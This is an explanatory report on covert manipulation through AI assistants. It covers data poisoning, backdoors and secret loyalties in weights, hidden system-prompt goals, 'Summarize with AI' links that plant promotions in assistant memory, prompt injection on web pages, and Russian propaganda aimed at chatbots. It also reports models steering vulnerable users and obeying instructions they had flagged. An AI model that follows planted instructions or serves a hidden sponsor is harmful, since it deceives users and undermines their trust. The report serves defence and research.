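# Detecting covert manipulation through AI in everyday software

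## What covert manipulation is and where it enters an AI product

Covert manipulation is the steering of a person's beliefs or choices toward an aim that is hidden from that person. Con artists and advertisers have long practised it, and artificial intelligence (AI) gives it a new channel because AI now suggests text in email programs, summarises web pages above search results, recommends products and answers questions. Most of these features run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what users type. One company, the developer, builds the model, and another, the operator, may run the product and set its instructions. Web pages and advertisements that neither company wrote can also shape what the user reads, so several parties, some unknown to the user, can influence a single answer.

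### What counts as covert manipulation

Researchers differ on what has to be hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), it is the influence itself. The manipulator exploits weak points in someone's decision-making, and the target is unaware of this and could not easily become aware of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots, emphasizes a hidden objective. This is the more useful test for AI products, because someone who asks a chatbot which bank to use expects the reply to influence her but doesn't expect that the recommended bank paid for it.

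The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a standing objection among philosophers to defining manipulation by concealment. Most people would call a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulative, or a relative who uses guilt, though neither hides anything. Susser and colleagues suspect that such people have usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, which seems strained in the teenager's case. But the objection shows only that some manipulation is open. A user can see a chatbot plead with her not to close the window, but she can't see a payment that influences its answers.

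Open persuasion, personalisation, honest error and unintended bias can also tilt an answer, but they are not covert manipulation. In open persuasion the aim is visible, as when a charity's chatbot, under the charity's own name, argues for a monthly donation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the honest form of this as rational persuasion, which has a transparent goal and uses facts and reasons that the listener can examine. Personalisation tilts the answer toward an aim that the user set. For example, a recipe assistant may leave out meat because the user once mentioned that they are vegetarian. An honest error serves no one's aim, as when an assistant gives a pharmacy's old closing time because its source was out of date. Unintended bias is a consistent lean that no one chose. An assistant trained mostly on text from English-language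 sites may suggest cereal and pancakes for breakfast far more often than rice porridge.

These cases can be compared with an example from *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), in which a cooking assistant mentions a particular brand of appliance without disclosing that the brand is a sponsor. The paper's term for a covert agenda expressed in a model's replies is "hidden intention". The assistant could give an identical reply innocently, because many reviewers like the brand or because the user once praised it. The cases differ in the aim behind the reply, which the reply itself does not show. Proof has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract, a leaked instruction or a comparison across many replies.

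The line between bias and manipulation can also move over time. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts notions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and warns that a system can learn manipulative behaviour that its designers never intended. The system may copy the behaviour from human writing, or learn it because developers trained it to maximise clicks, approval or viewing time and manipulation happens to raise those numbers. At that stage there is an incentive, but perhaps nobody intends to manipulate users. Once the operator measures the effect, sees that the business benefits from it and leaves it in place, it becomes hard to defend calling it an accident.

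### Where someone can tilt an answer

Suppose a user asks the assistant in her browser where to keep the deposit for a flat she hopes to buy in three years. A bank, or someone acting for it, would like the assistant to recommend that bank, and there are at least six places in the product where they could try to influence the answer.

The earliest entry point is the training data, the text the model learned from. Developers gather much of it from the public web, so an outsider can publish pages that praise the bank and hope the next collection includes them. Planting text to change what a model learns is a form of data poisoning. This is slow and uncertain for an outsider, who has to wait for a new model and has little control over what the developer filters out.

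Training turns that text into model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who can train the weights further can change the model's behaviour directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines tampering as interference with a system's development that alters how it behaves once in use. A tamperer might insert a backdoor, a trigger that sets off a particular behaviour, or a secret loyalty, a trained tendency to advance one party's interests while appearing to work normally. In experiments, researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. It is not established whether anyone could do this to a commercial model in practice, and experts disagree about whether ordinary security would stop them.

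The system prompt is far easier to change. It contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users usually do not see. One added line telling the model to favour the bank's accounts and not mention the partnership would be enough. Srivastav and colleagues cite a 2023 report of mental-health apps whose operators had prompted them to promote drug sales, with no notice to users that this was advertising.

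Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such instructions in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They used system prompts to give Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. One prompt told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. Another gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side. The model could shift both beliefs and behaviour, though results differed by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success, so counting suspicious phrases is a poor measure of harm. As the second prompt suggests, fact-checkers also face a difficulty, because an operator can pursue a hidden aim by choosing which true statements to present.

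The next place manipulation can enter is assistant memory, the facts and preferences that an assistant stores and applies in later conversations. Our saver may have told it last spring that she dislikes risk, and a good answer should take that into account. A stored note that she trusts this particular bank would influence the answer in the same way, even though she never wrote it, and would keep influencing later conversations.

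The assistant may then search the web and build its reply from a few pages. The bank can write pages aimed at the assistant. An outsider can go further and attempt a prompt injection by placing a command in a page, hoping the model will treat this third-party text as an instruction. The outsider needs a page that the assistant is likely to retrieve, but no access to the developer or the operator.

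The last place manipulation can enter is the interface, which controls how the reply appears on screen. Even if the model's text is fair, the operator can put the bank's button directly beneath it, list the bank's account first or print "sponsored" in pale grey. According to Bengio and colleagues, many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations. This is open advertising when it is clearly labelled, but it becomes covert as the label gets harder to notice.

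| Entry point | Who can change it | Whom one change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer and its staff; outsiders who publish text that the developer collects | Users of every product built on the resulting model |
| Model weights | The developer; an operator that trains its own copy; an insider or intruder | Users of every product that runs the altered copy |
| System prompt | The operator; an insider or intruder at the operator | All users of the product, or a group the operator selects |
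| Assistant memory | The user; the operator; an outsider whose text the assistant stores | One user, across later conversations |
| Retrieved web pages | Almost anyone who can publish; advertisers; whoever ranks the search results | Everyone whose question brings up the page |
| Interface | The operator; advertisers that buy placement from it | All users of the product, or a group the operator selects |

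AI-run accounts that pose as people are a different route to influence, because their targets believe they are talking to another person and have not turned to an AI product. The University of Zurich's experiment on the discussion site Reddit, which became public in 2025, used such accounts.

### Why ordinary software widens the opportunity

Many people now use these products. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), which draws on a 2025 survey, found that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months. Among those aged 16 to 24, the share was 64%.

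Frequent AI use is growing quickly, although pollsters disagree about how common it is. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos. The March figure is a third of what Pew had found for daily chatbot use a month earlier, probably because the polls used different questions and samples. The rise within the Epoch AI and Ipsos polling is therefore more reliable than either pollster's estimate of the level.

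Figures on chatbot use also miss people who never chose to use AI. Pew found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another 10% were not sure whether they did, which leaves them poorly placed to notice if a summary was slanted. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), which reports more recent Pew data, puts the share who see these summaries at least sometimes at 77%.

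The operator of a popular assistant already has a large audience, which removes an obstacle that normally protects the public. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting persuasive content in front of people often costs more than producing it, which is one reason to expect less manipulation in the world than laboratory results suggest. With a single edit to the assistant's system prompt, the operator can affect the next million answers, which reach people just after they have asked for advice.

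The same edit is hard for outsiders to see. A newspaper's rivals can buy a copy and spot a slanted story, but an AI product writes each reply for one person, who usually sees no one else's, and there is no public edition to compare it with. The slant may also be selective. Srivastav and colleagues cite work in which a model answered most users properly but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable, so a tester who did not seem vulnerable would have found nothing wrong.

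Replies also vary even when the user and the question stay the same, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Srivastav and colleagues tested public models for ten categories of hidden intention, using five prompts and three models for each category. Every model produced at least one example of the category under test, but the behaviour came and went between runs of the same prompt. The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, and the categories include excessive caution and vagueness, so the results are weak evidence of how common deliberate manipulation is. They do show that one test is not enough. If a slant appears in one reply out of 50, a tester who asks the question 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. She would need roughly 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single odd reply would still prove very little.

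Carroll and colleagues doubt that researchers can rely on asking users what they noticed. People are often wrong about how a system works, and the question itself can lead them to answer yes. Studying a live product from the inside generally requires its owner's permission, which owners rarely give when the findings might embarrass them. Bengio and colleagues find only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory. That is a good reason not to assume it is widespread, but it would be more reassuring if outsiders could easily study these products.

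### What "lightly regulated" means

In the United States and the European Union, a company can generally release a writing assistant, an email summariser, a shopping chatbot or a general-purpose chatbot without a regulator's approval. No general rule requires the company to let an outside auditor search the product for hidden steering, to publish the system prompt, or to report how often replies favoured a paying partner. Stricter rules apply to certain uses, such as medical devices and hiring, and to the largest models and online platforms. Ordinary advertising and consumer law still applies, and the EU bans some manipulative AI, but the ban does not mean that anyone checked a product before its release.

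Most AI risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law, according to Bengio and colleagues. They count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025.

### Two kinds of audit and two kinds of error

An auditor can look inside the model or run a black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs. For the savings question, a researcher with ordinary accounts could ask it several hundred times, varying the wording and the details of the imaginary saver, and count how often the answers mention each bank. The count reflects the combined effect of nearly everything that shapes the answers, including the system prompt and the retrieved pages, so it does not show what caused any tilt. Fresh accounts also have empty memories, so the test would miss a note planted in a real user's account.

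A white-box audit also inspects the model's weights and its internal activity as it produces a reply. This may expose a preference that the model shows only in rare circumstances, but outsiders seldom have the necessary access unless the developer has released the weights. An audit confined to the weights would find nothing wrong if the operator had put the bank's name in the system prompt or sold the bank the button under the answer.

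Checking replies in bulk usually means using a detector, a program that flags replies that look manipulative. Its false positive rate is the share of innocent replies that it flags, so 50 flags among 1,000 innocent replies make a rate of 5%. Its false negative rate is the share of manipulative replies that it misses, so missing 4 out of 20 makes a rate of 20%. Setting a given detector to flag more replies generally lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. A detector's precision is the share of flagged replies that are in fact manipulative. It depends on both error rates and on prevalence, the share of all replies that are manipulative. A journalist about to accuse a bank needs very few false positives, while a regulator choosing which products to examine more closely can tolerate more of them, provided that the detector misses few manipulative replies.

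## Web links that write promotions into an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers described how companies were trying to get advertising into the memory of people's AI assistants. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant and asks it to summarise the page. On some sites, the button also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. It is a commercial form of memory poisoning, in which an outsider puts false facts or unauthorised instructions into an assistant's memory to affect later answers.

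### How a link becomes a stored preference

The buttons work because most major assistants accept web addresses that include the text of a question. A click opens a new conversation with that text already in the input box, and whoever makes the button writes the text. One prompt in Microsoft's sample asked for a summary of a blog post and then told the assistant to remember the blog as the go-to source for cryptocurrency and finance "in future conversations".

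The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots in which Microsoft demonstrated the technique with an invented productivity website. Anyone who hovered over the button could see the whole instruction. It appeared again in the assistant's input box, but by then the assistant was already answering. Afterwards, the assistant's memory listed the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice, although that preference came from the site's instruction.

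The effect outlasts the conversation because the assistant keeps its memories outside the chat. When the user asks something new, the software gives the model some or all of the stored entries along with the question. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) divides the process into three steps. The system has to save the planted text, retrieve it in a later conversation, and produce an answer that reflects it. If those steps succeeded 80%, 90% and 50% of the time, the planted text would sway about 36% of later answers on the subject. But the text has to be saved only once, while the other two steps are repeated with every related question until someone deletes the entry.

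An outsider can also hide the instruction in an email, document or web page that the assistant reads, or persuade the user to paste it in. A link has an advantage over hidden text because it puts the prompt where the user's own words normally go. The prompt then looks to the assistant like a sincere request from the user to remember something, which is the kind of request memory features are designed to fulfil.

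### A marketing technique and its defenders

The method came from marketing. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) published link templates for five AI services, a free link generator and a website plugin. Yesilyurt called the idea "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting pages ranked highly in search results. Yesilyurt suggested that online shops use the links before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already remember the brand when customers asked what to buy. Microsoft traced the prompts it found to ready-made tools of this kind.

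In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, the SEO consultant Casey Markee defends the buttons, arguing that readers can see and edit the prompt, that the memory affects only their own account, and that the result is closer to a bookmark than to an attack. Some readers clearly find the buttons useful, as those on one large food blog clicked them 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary.

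Markee condemns instructions that a site hides from its readers, but approves of a prompt that asks for a recipe summary and tells the assistant to remember the site for gluten-free baking. Microsoft's examples of poisoning use almost the same wording. They therefore disagree about whether showing someone a prompt counts as asking for their consent. A site that labels its button "Remember this site" is asking for consent, but the label "Summarize with AI" leaves out the instruction to remember the site. Microsoft also found that the prompts ran automatically, which leaves users little time to edit them. When a recommendation appears weeks later, the user has no obvious reason to connect it with the click. Some in the SEO trade also object, and Search Engine Journal criticised buttons that inject an "unexpected prompt".

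### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts meant to promote companies by influencing an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Every case Microsoft found involved a real business rather than a hacker or scammer, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of sales copy, including lists of product features.

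The figure of 50 is the number of different wordings. Microsoft did not publish how many emails contained them, how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything, so the audience could have been tiny or very large. The machine-written summary in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an OECD incident database entry, misreports the number of companies as more than 50.

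Criminals could use the same method, because nothing checks who wrote the link. A fraudulent broker could ask an assistant to remember it as a trusted source as easily as a recipe site could. The instruction could also affect more than recommendations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a web page that leads an assistant to record that its user prefers to skip two-factor verification, the second check at login, so that later sessions omit it. Microsoft also warns that even an honest company's button could help someone dishonest, because an assistant that treats the company's site as authoritative may give extra weight to comments that anyone can post there. Microsoft reports no case of this.

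### Searching links for telltale words

The researchers could find these prompts because the links contain their full text. Microsoft has published searches that other security teams can run on emails, Microsoft Teams messages and links that employees have clicked. The searches find links to the web domains of AI assistants, decode the prompt in each link and flag it if it contains a word such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" or "cite".

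This method can search a lot of traffic with few resources, and it can catch an attempt even if nobody has clicked the link. It also produces unusually good evidence, because a matching link contains the instruction and usually the name of the company that benefits.

A word search misses prompts that are phrased differently, including most prompts in other languages. It also misses prompts behind shortened links, which Yesilyurt recommends for tracking clicks. Microsoft's published searches would not catch all of Yesilyurt's own templates. Two of the five templates open Grok through x.com and Google's AI Mode through google.com, and neither domain is on Microsoft's list. The searches would also match an innocent link that asks for a summary of an article about the future of farming, so someone has to read the results. Microsoft gives no error rates.

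Few people have the data to search for these links. An email provider can examine links across its service, and an employer with the right security software can examine its own staff's messages. If a reader clicks a button on a web page, the link never passes through email, so an investigator would need browser history or network logs. Outside researchers can collect buttons from public pages but cannot see who clicked them.

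None of these records shows what the assistant saved or how its later answers changed. The company that runs the assistant is best placed to observe this. Microsoft could in principle trace a link's effects within its own assistant, Copilot, but it would normally see only the link when the target is a competitor's product. Anyone else would need the cooperation of the assistant's operator to measure the effect, or volunteers willing to share their stored memories and conversations.

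### Whether planted memories change answers

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure whether they changed recommendations or caused harm. It reported that their success varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after an earlier click on one of these links is hypothetical.

Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories in systems built on six recent models and then started new conversations. When a new question was related to the planted memory, the system retrieved the memory about nine times in ten. Once retrieved, the memory influenced the model's behaviour in between four in ten and nearly nine in ten cases, depending on the model and the task. It seldom affected unrelated questions. This is at odds with a warning from the security company Forcepoint, covered in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into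 'remembering' fake facts*, that such "facts" resurface in unrelated tasks weeks later. An effect limited to related questions would still be enough for an advertiser, since a bank that wants to sell savings accounts needs to influence only questions about savings.

These results do not translate directly into a success rate for the buttons. Pulipaka and colleagues hid their instructions in documents and used an automated search to find wording that worked. A simpler attack, a fake user review containing the planted claim, rarely worked on some of the models. The buttons' success rate could be lower because the marketers' prompts are also simple, or higher because those prompts arrive as though the user had typed them.

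The user's history also affects how well poisoning works. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested several memory systems after filling them with ordinary conversations. Poisoning still worked, but less well than before, because the planted entries had to compete with everything else in the memory. Tests on nearly empty accounts may therefore exaggerate the risk to someone who has used an assistant for years.

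A planted preference can also change what an assistant leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with questions whose answers depend on the user's values. With neutral memories, two models never chose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. With a planted preference, they chose without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of answers. An omission is harder to detect than a false statement because it gives the user no claim to check against another source.

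There is little evidence that the buttons benefit sites commercially. Visits from ChatGPT to the food blog that Markee studied rose from 232 in one five-month period to 1,835 in the same months a year later. But the blog had introduced written summaries along with the buttons, and AI referrals may have been growing anyway. Markee finds no evidence that the buttons lead AI systems to cite a site more often at scale.

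### Later counts of hidden instructions on web pages

Two later studies in 2026 looked for instructions in web pages themselves. Most of these instructions target whatever the AI system is doing when it reads the page and have nothing to do with memory, so the studies measure prompt injection more broadly. The instructions also differ from ordinary articles that propagandists publish in the hope that a chatbot will retrieve and repeat them, since those articles need not contain any instructions.

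Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 public archive for 3,963 phrases that suggest planted instructions. They confirmed 12,075 such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million, on only 285 hosts. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387, of which 1,521 tried to manipulate reputations. Some of these promoted a product, and others demanded a positive review or a citation of the page. Far more instructions tried to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing a site's content. Most of the instructions were invisible to human visitors.

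The researchers then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for the closed commercial ones. In some runs, a model appeared to resist only because the page was too long for it to process. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

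This search has the same weaknesses as Microsoft's. Fewer than half of the phrase matches in the public archive were real planted instructions, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that their search would miss disguised or non-English instructions, and pages that a site shows only to AI systems.

Google scanned the same archive and reported in April 2026 that some businesses were using hidden instructions to promote themselves, in at least one case with text that seemed to come from an automated SEO tool. It also found that malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google classifies only attempts to steal data or cause damage as malicious, so the figure does not show that covert promotion grew.

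### Defences and what they ask of the user

Filtering requires no action from the user, because the company that runs the assistant blocks prompts that match known patterns. Microsoft reports that several attacks no longer work in Copilot, but it gives no success rates. A filter has the same problem as a word search, and it is harder to get right because users sometimes do want an assistant to remember a favourite website.

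Companies can also separate the user's instructions from outside content, without any effort by the user. The software marks text from a page or document as outside content, and the developer tells the model not to save memories because of it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, defences of this kind almost eliminated planted memories on some models but left others exposed. Stricter instructions to the model also helped, but on some models attackers recovered much of their success by changing their wording. The models still saved what users directly asked them to under the stricter instructions. Text from a pre-filled link looks like a direct request from the user, so these defences could miss it unless the assistant treats it as outside content too.

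An assistant could ask before saving anything from a link, but this would help only if the user saw exactly what they were approving. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes an attack in which the user's "yes" to a different question triggers the save. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers cannot "solve" prompt injection and then stop working on it.

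Visible and editable memory requires the most effort from users. Microsoft advises them to check where AI links lead, review their stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. OpenAI has made some of this easier in ChatGPT. Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's May announcement of a feature that shows users what information helped to personalise an answer. However, OpenAI warns on its help page that the feature "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

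ChatGPT also saves more without being asked. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes a background process that selects memories from past chats and a new page where users can review and correct them. In OpenAI's own tests, the upgrade raised the system's score for following users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. An assistant that gets better at following real preferences will probably also get better at following planted ones, unless the company gets better at keeping them out.

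Even a careful user may overlook an entry that names a plausible website as a preferred source. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain any recommendation that looks suspicious, but the model would generate that explanation with the same planted memory in its context. Asking the original question several times with memory on and several times with it off would be more informative. If the answers differ and the user finds the planted entry, deleting it may not be enough, because ChatGPT can also draw on past chats. The user may also need to delete the conversation that the button opened.

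## Propaganda sites written for chatbots to repeat

An outsider can also influence a chatbot without instructing it, by publishing articles that a model may later learn from or find in a search. Researchers suspect this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian sites that publish millions of articles a year but have very few readers.

The network launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted about 150 sites in dozens of languages in its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), with addresses such as NATO.News-Pravda.com. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company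 in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. One of the network's English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, while the site of the Russian state broadcaster RT had about 14.4 million. In February 2025, the nonprofit warned that a network publishing so much for so few readers was probably writing for AI models, a tactic it called "LLM (large language model) grooming".

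### Two routes into an answer

The network's articles can reach an answer through a model's training data or through live retrieval, when the chatbot searches the web before it replies. A model that learned a claim in training may repeat it without linking to a source, even with web search turned off. With live retrieval, an article published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. The chatbot often links to the page, and the claim should disappear from its answers when search is off.

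Testers can ask the same question with search on and off to help tell whether a false claim came from search results or from training. The date of the claim also helps, since a false story about last week's events is very unlikely to have come from training.

The best evidence that propaganda can influence chatbots through their training data concerns China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a large Chinese-language training dataset with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found overlapping text in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. When they further trained a small open model on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original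 model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models could also complete distinctive state-media phrases in 3–10% of attempts, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. These findings show that state propaganda can influence models through training, but not that the Pravda network has done so.

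### A third of answers or a twentieth

For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, analysts wrote an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malign request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. An answer could count as a repeat even if it advised caution.

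*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much lower rates. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on one day in April 2025. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim.

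The choice of questions explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote three about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and based another five on details from Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists the citations for each question. With the same chatbots on the same day, the widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers, NewsGuard's questions produced 14 in 160 (9%), and the obscure claims produced 20 in 160 (12.5%).

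The wording of a question also matters. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited a Pravda site. The two tests used different sets of chatbots and measured different outcomes, so this comparison is only rough. Still, a "why" question invites an explanation of the ban rather than a check on whether it happened.

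NewsGuard's average also combines very different kinds of user. If, hypothetically, chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers to innocent questions, 30% of answers to leading ones and 65% of answers to malign ones, the average would be about a third, so the two audits could both be right. NewsGuard defends the mix in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying it has seen all three kinds of use in practice. That is a good reason to test all three, but it doesn't show that a third of real users are malign.

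The Harvard average of 8% also obscures differences between chatbots and between questions. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, and Grok-2 produced the other six. On three questions, Copilot cited a Pravda site in all eight of its answers. The average therefore understates how likely a Pravda citation was for someone who asked Copilot about biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If the network had groomed the models, they argue, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They did not, which is reasonable evidence that the models had not absorbed the network's views in general. It is weaker evidence about retrieval, because a propagandist who wants to be found in searches will succeed first where there is little competition. Invented events are also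 data voids, since reputable newspapers don't report a battle that never happened. The researchers accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they think the Pravda network translates material too indiscriminately to be doing so deliberately. They let each chatbot decide whether to search, so their results do not separate the effects of training from those of search.

### The audits of 2026

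Later audits report different rates, again depending on the questions asked. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is the largest audit and reports the lowest rate. Its automated system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the questions drawn from propaganda matched Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

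The highest rate of repetition comes from questions chosen to have no good answer online. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, but many of those answers named the Russian source or added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in roughly 34% of all its answers and Claude in roughly 20%.

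The think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 chatbot answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims in three styles, one of them malign | Repeating the claim, sometimes with a caveat | 34% |
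| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, some broad and some obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with attribution | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Thousands of questions generated from propaganda | Matching a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

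NewsGuard also regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false news claims, including claims that aren't Russian propaganda. The rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots beginning to search the web and declining fewer questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January 2026. NewsGuard tested the chatbots again in May, but the results are behind a sign-up form.

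None of these audits measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind, or how often real users ask such questions.

### Tracing an answer to its source

The simplest form of source tracing compares the links in an answer with a list of known propaganda sites. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, counted citations in its study because researchers can check a link but have no agreed standard for judging bias (FDD, 2026).

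A link does not prove that the source influenced the answer. In the Harvard study, 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda did not use it to support the false claim. But only one of those 30 included a warning that the site was known for disinformation, and ten presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports".

The absence of a link also proves little. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 answers, while about 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of the repeats contained no such link. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so its researchers had to look for sources in the wording of the answers.

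Domain lists also miss copies, because the network keeps adding domains and other sites can repeat its material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites, which puts the claims on a more respected site. In the Chinese training data, only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated news came from a known government or news domain.

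Asking chatbots the same questions in different languages can reveal differences that testing in one language would miss. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* compared the search results saved with each model's Russian and English answers to the same questions. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 English ones. However, a search in Russian will naturally find more Russian sites, and their presence in the results doesn't show that the model used them.

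When a chatbot's answers differ between languages, a tester still needs to check each one against the facts to find out which is wrong. With search off, Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian in two of three rounds.

When an answer has no citation, researchers can compare models with each other. Min's *Propaganda AI* describes a method that flags a model when its answers are both highly certain and different from those of other models. The method could miss a false claim that every model had learned from the same web pages.

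### Influence without proof of intent

An audit can show that a chatbot repeated a claim from a Pravda site, but investigators need evidence about the publisher to show that someone planted the claim for chatbots. A site with high output and few readers may be aimed at chatbots, or it may be the work of a contractor who copies articles cheaply to impress a client. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

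State media can also influence models indirectly and unintentionally. Waight and colleagues think the effect they found in China has so far arisen this way, because the state was shaping what people read and developers then collected the text.

Statements by propagandists are more direct evidence. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treats the Pravda network as an example of this strategy, but does not report that Dougan runs it.

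Leaked documents provide stronger evidence about a different operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents describe plans to influence chatbots and search engines through sites that resemble Wikipedia, news outlets and think tanks. The plan for Germany alone called for about 200,000 web pages. The documents don't show whether the plans succeeded.

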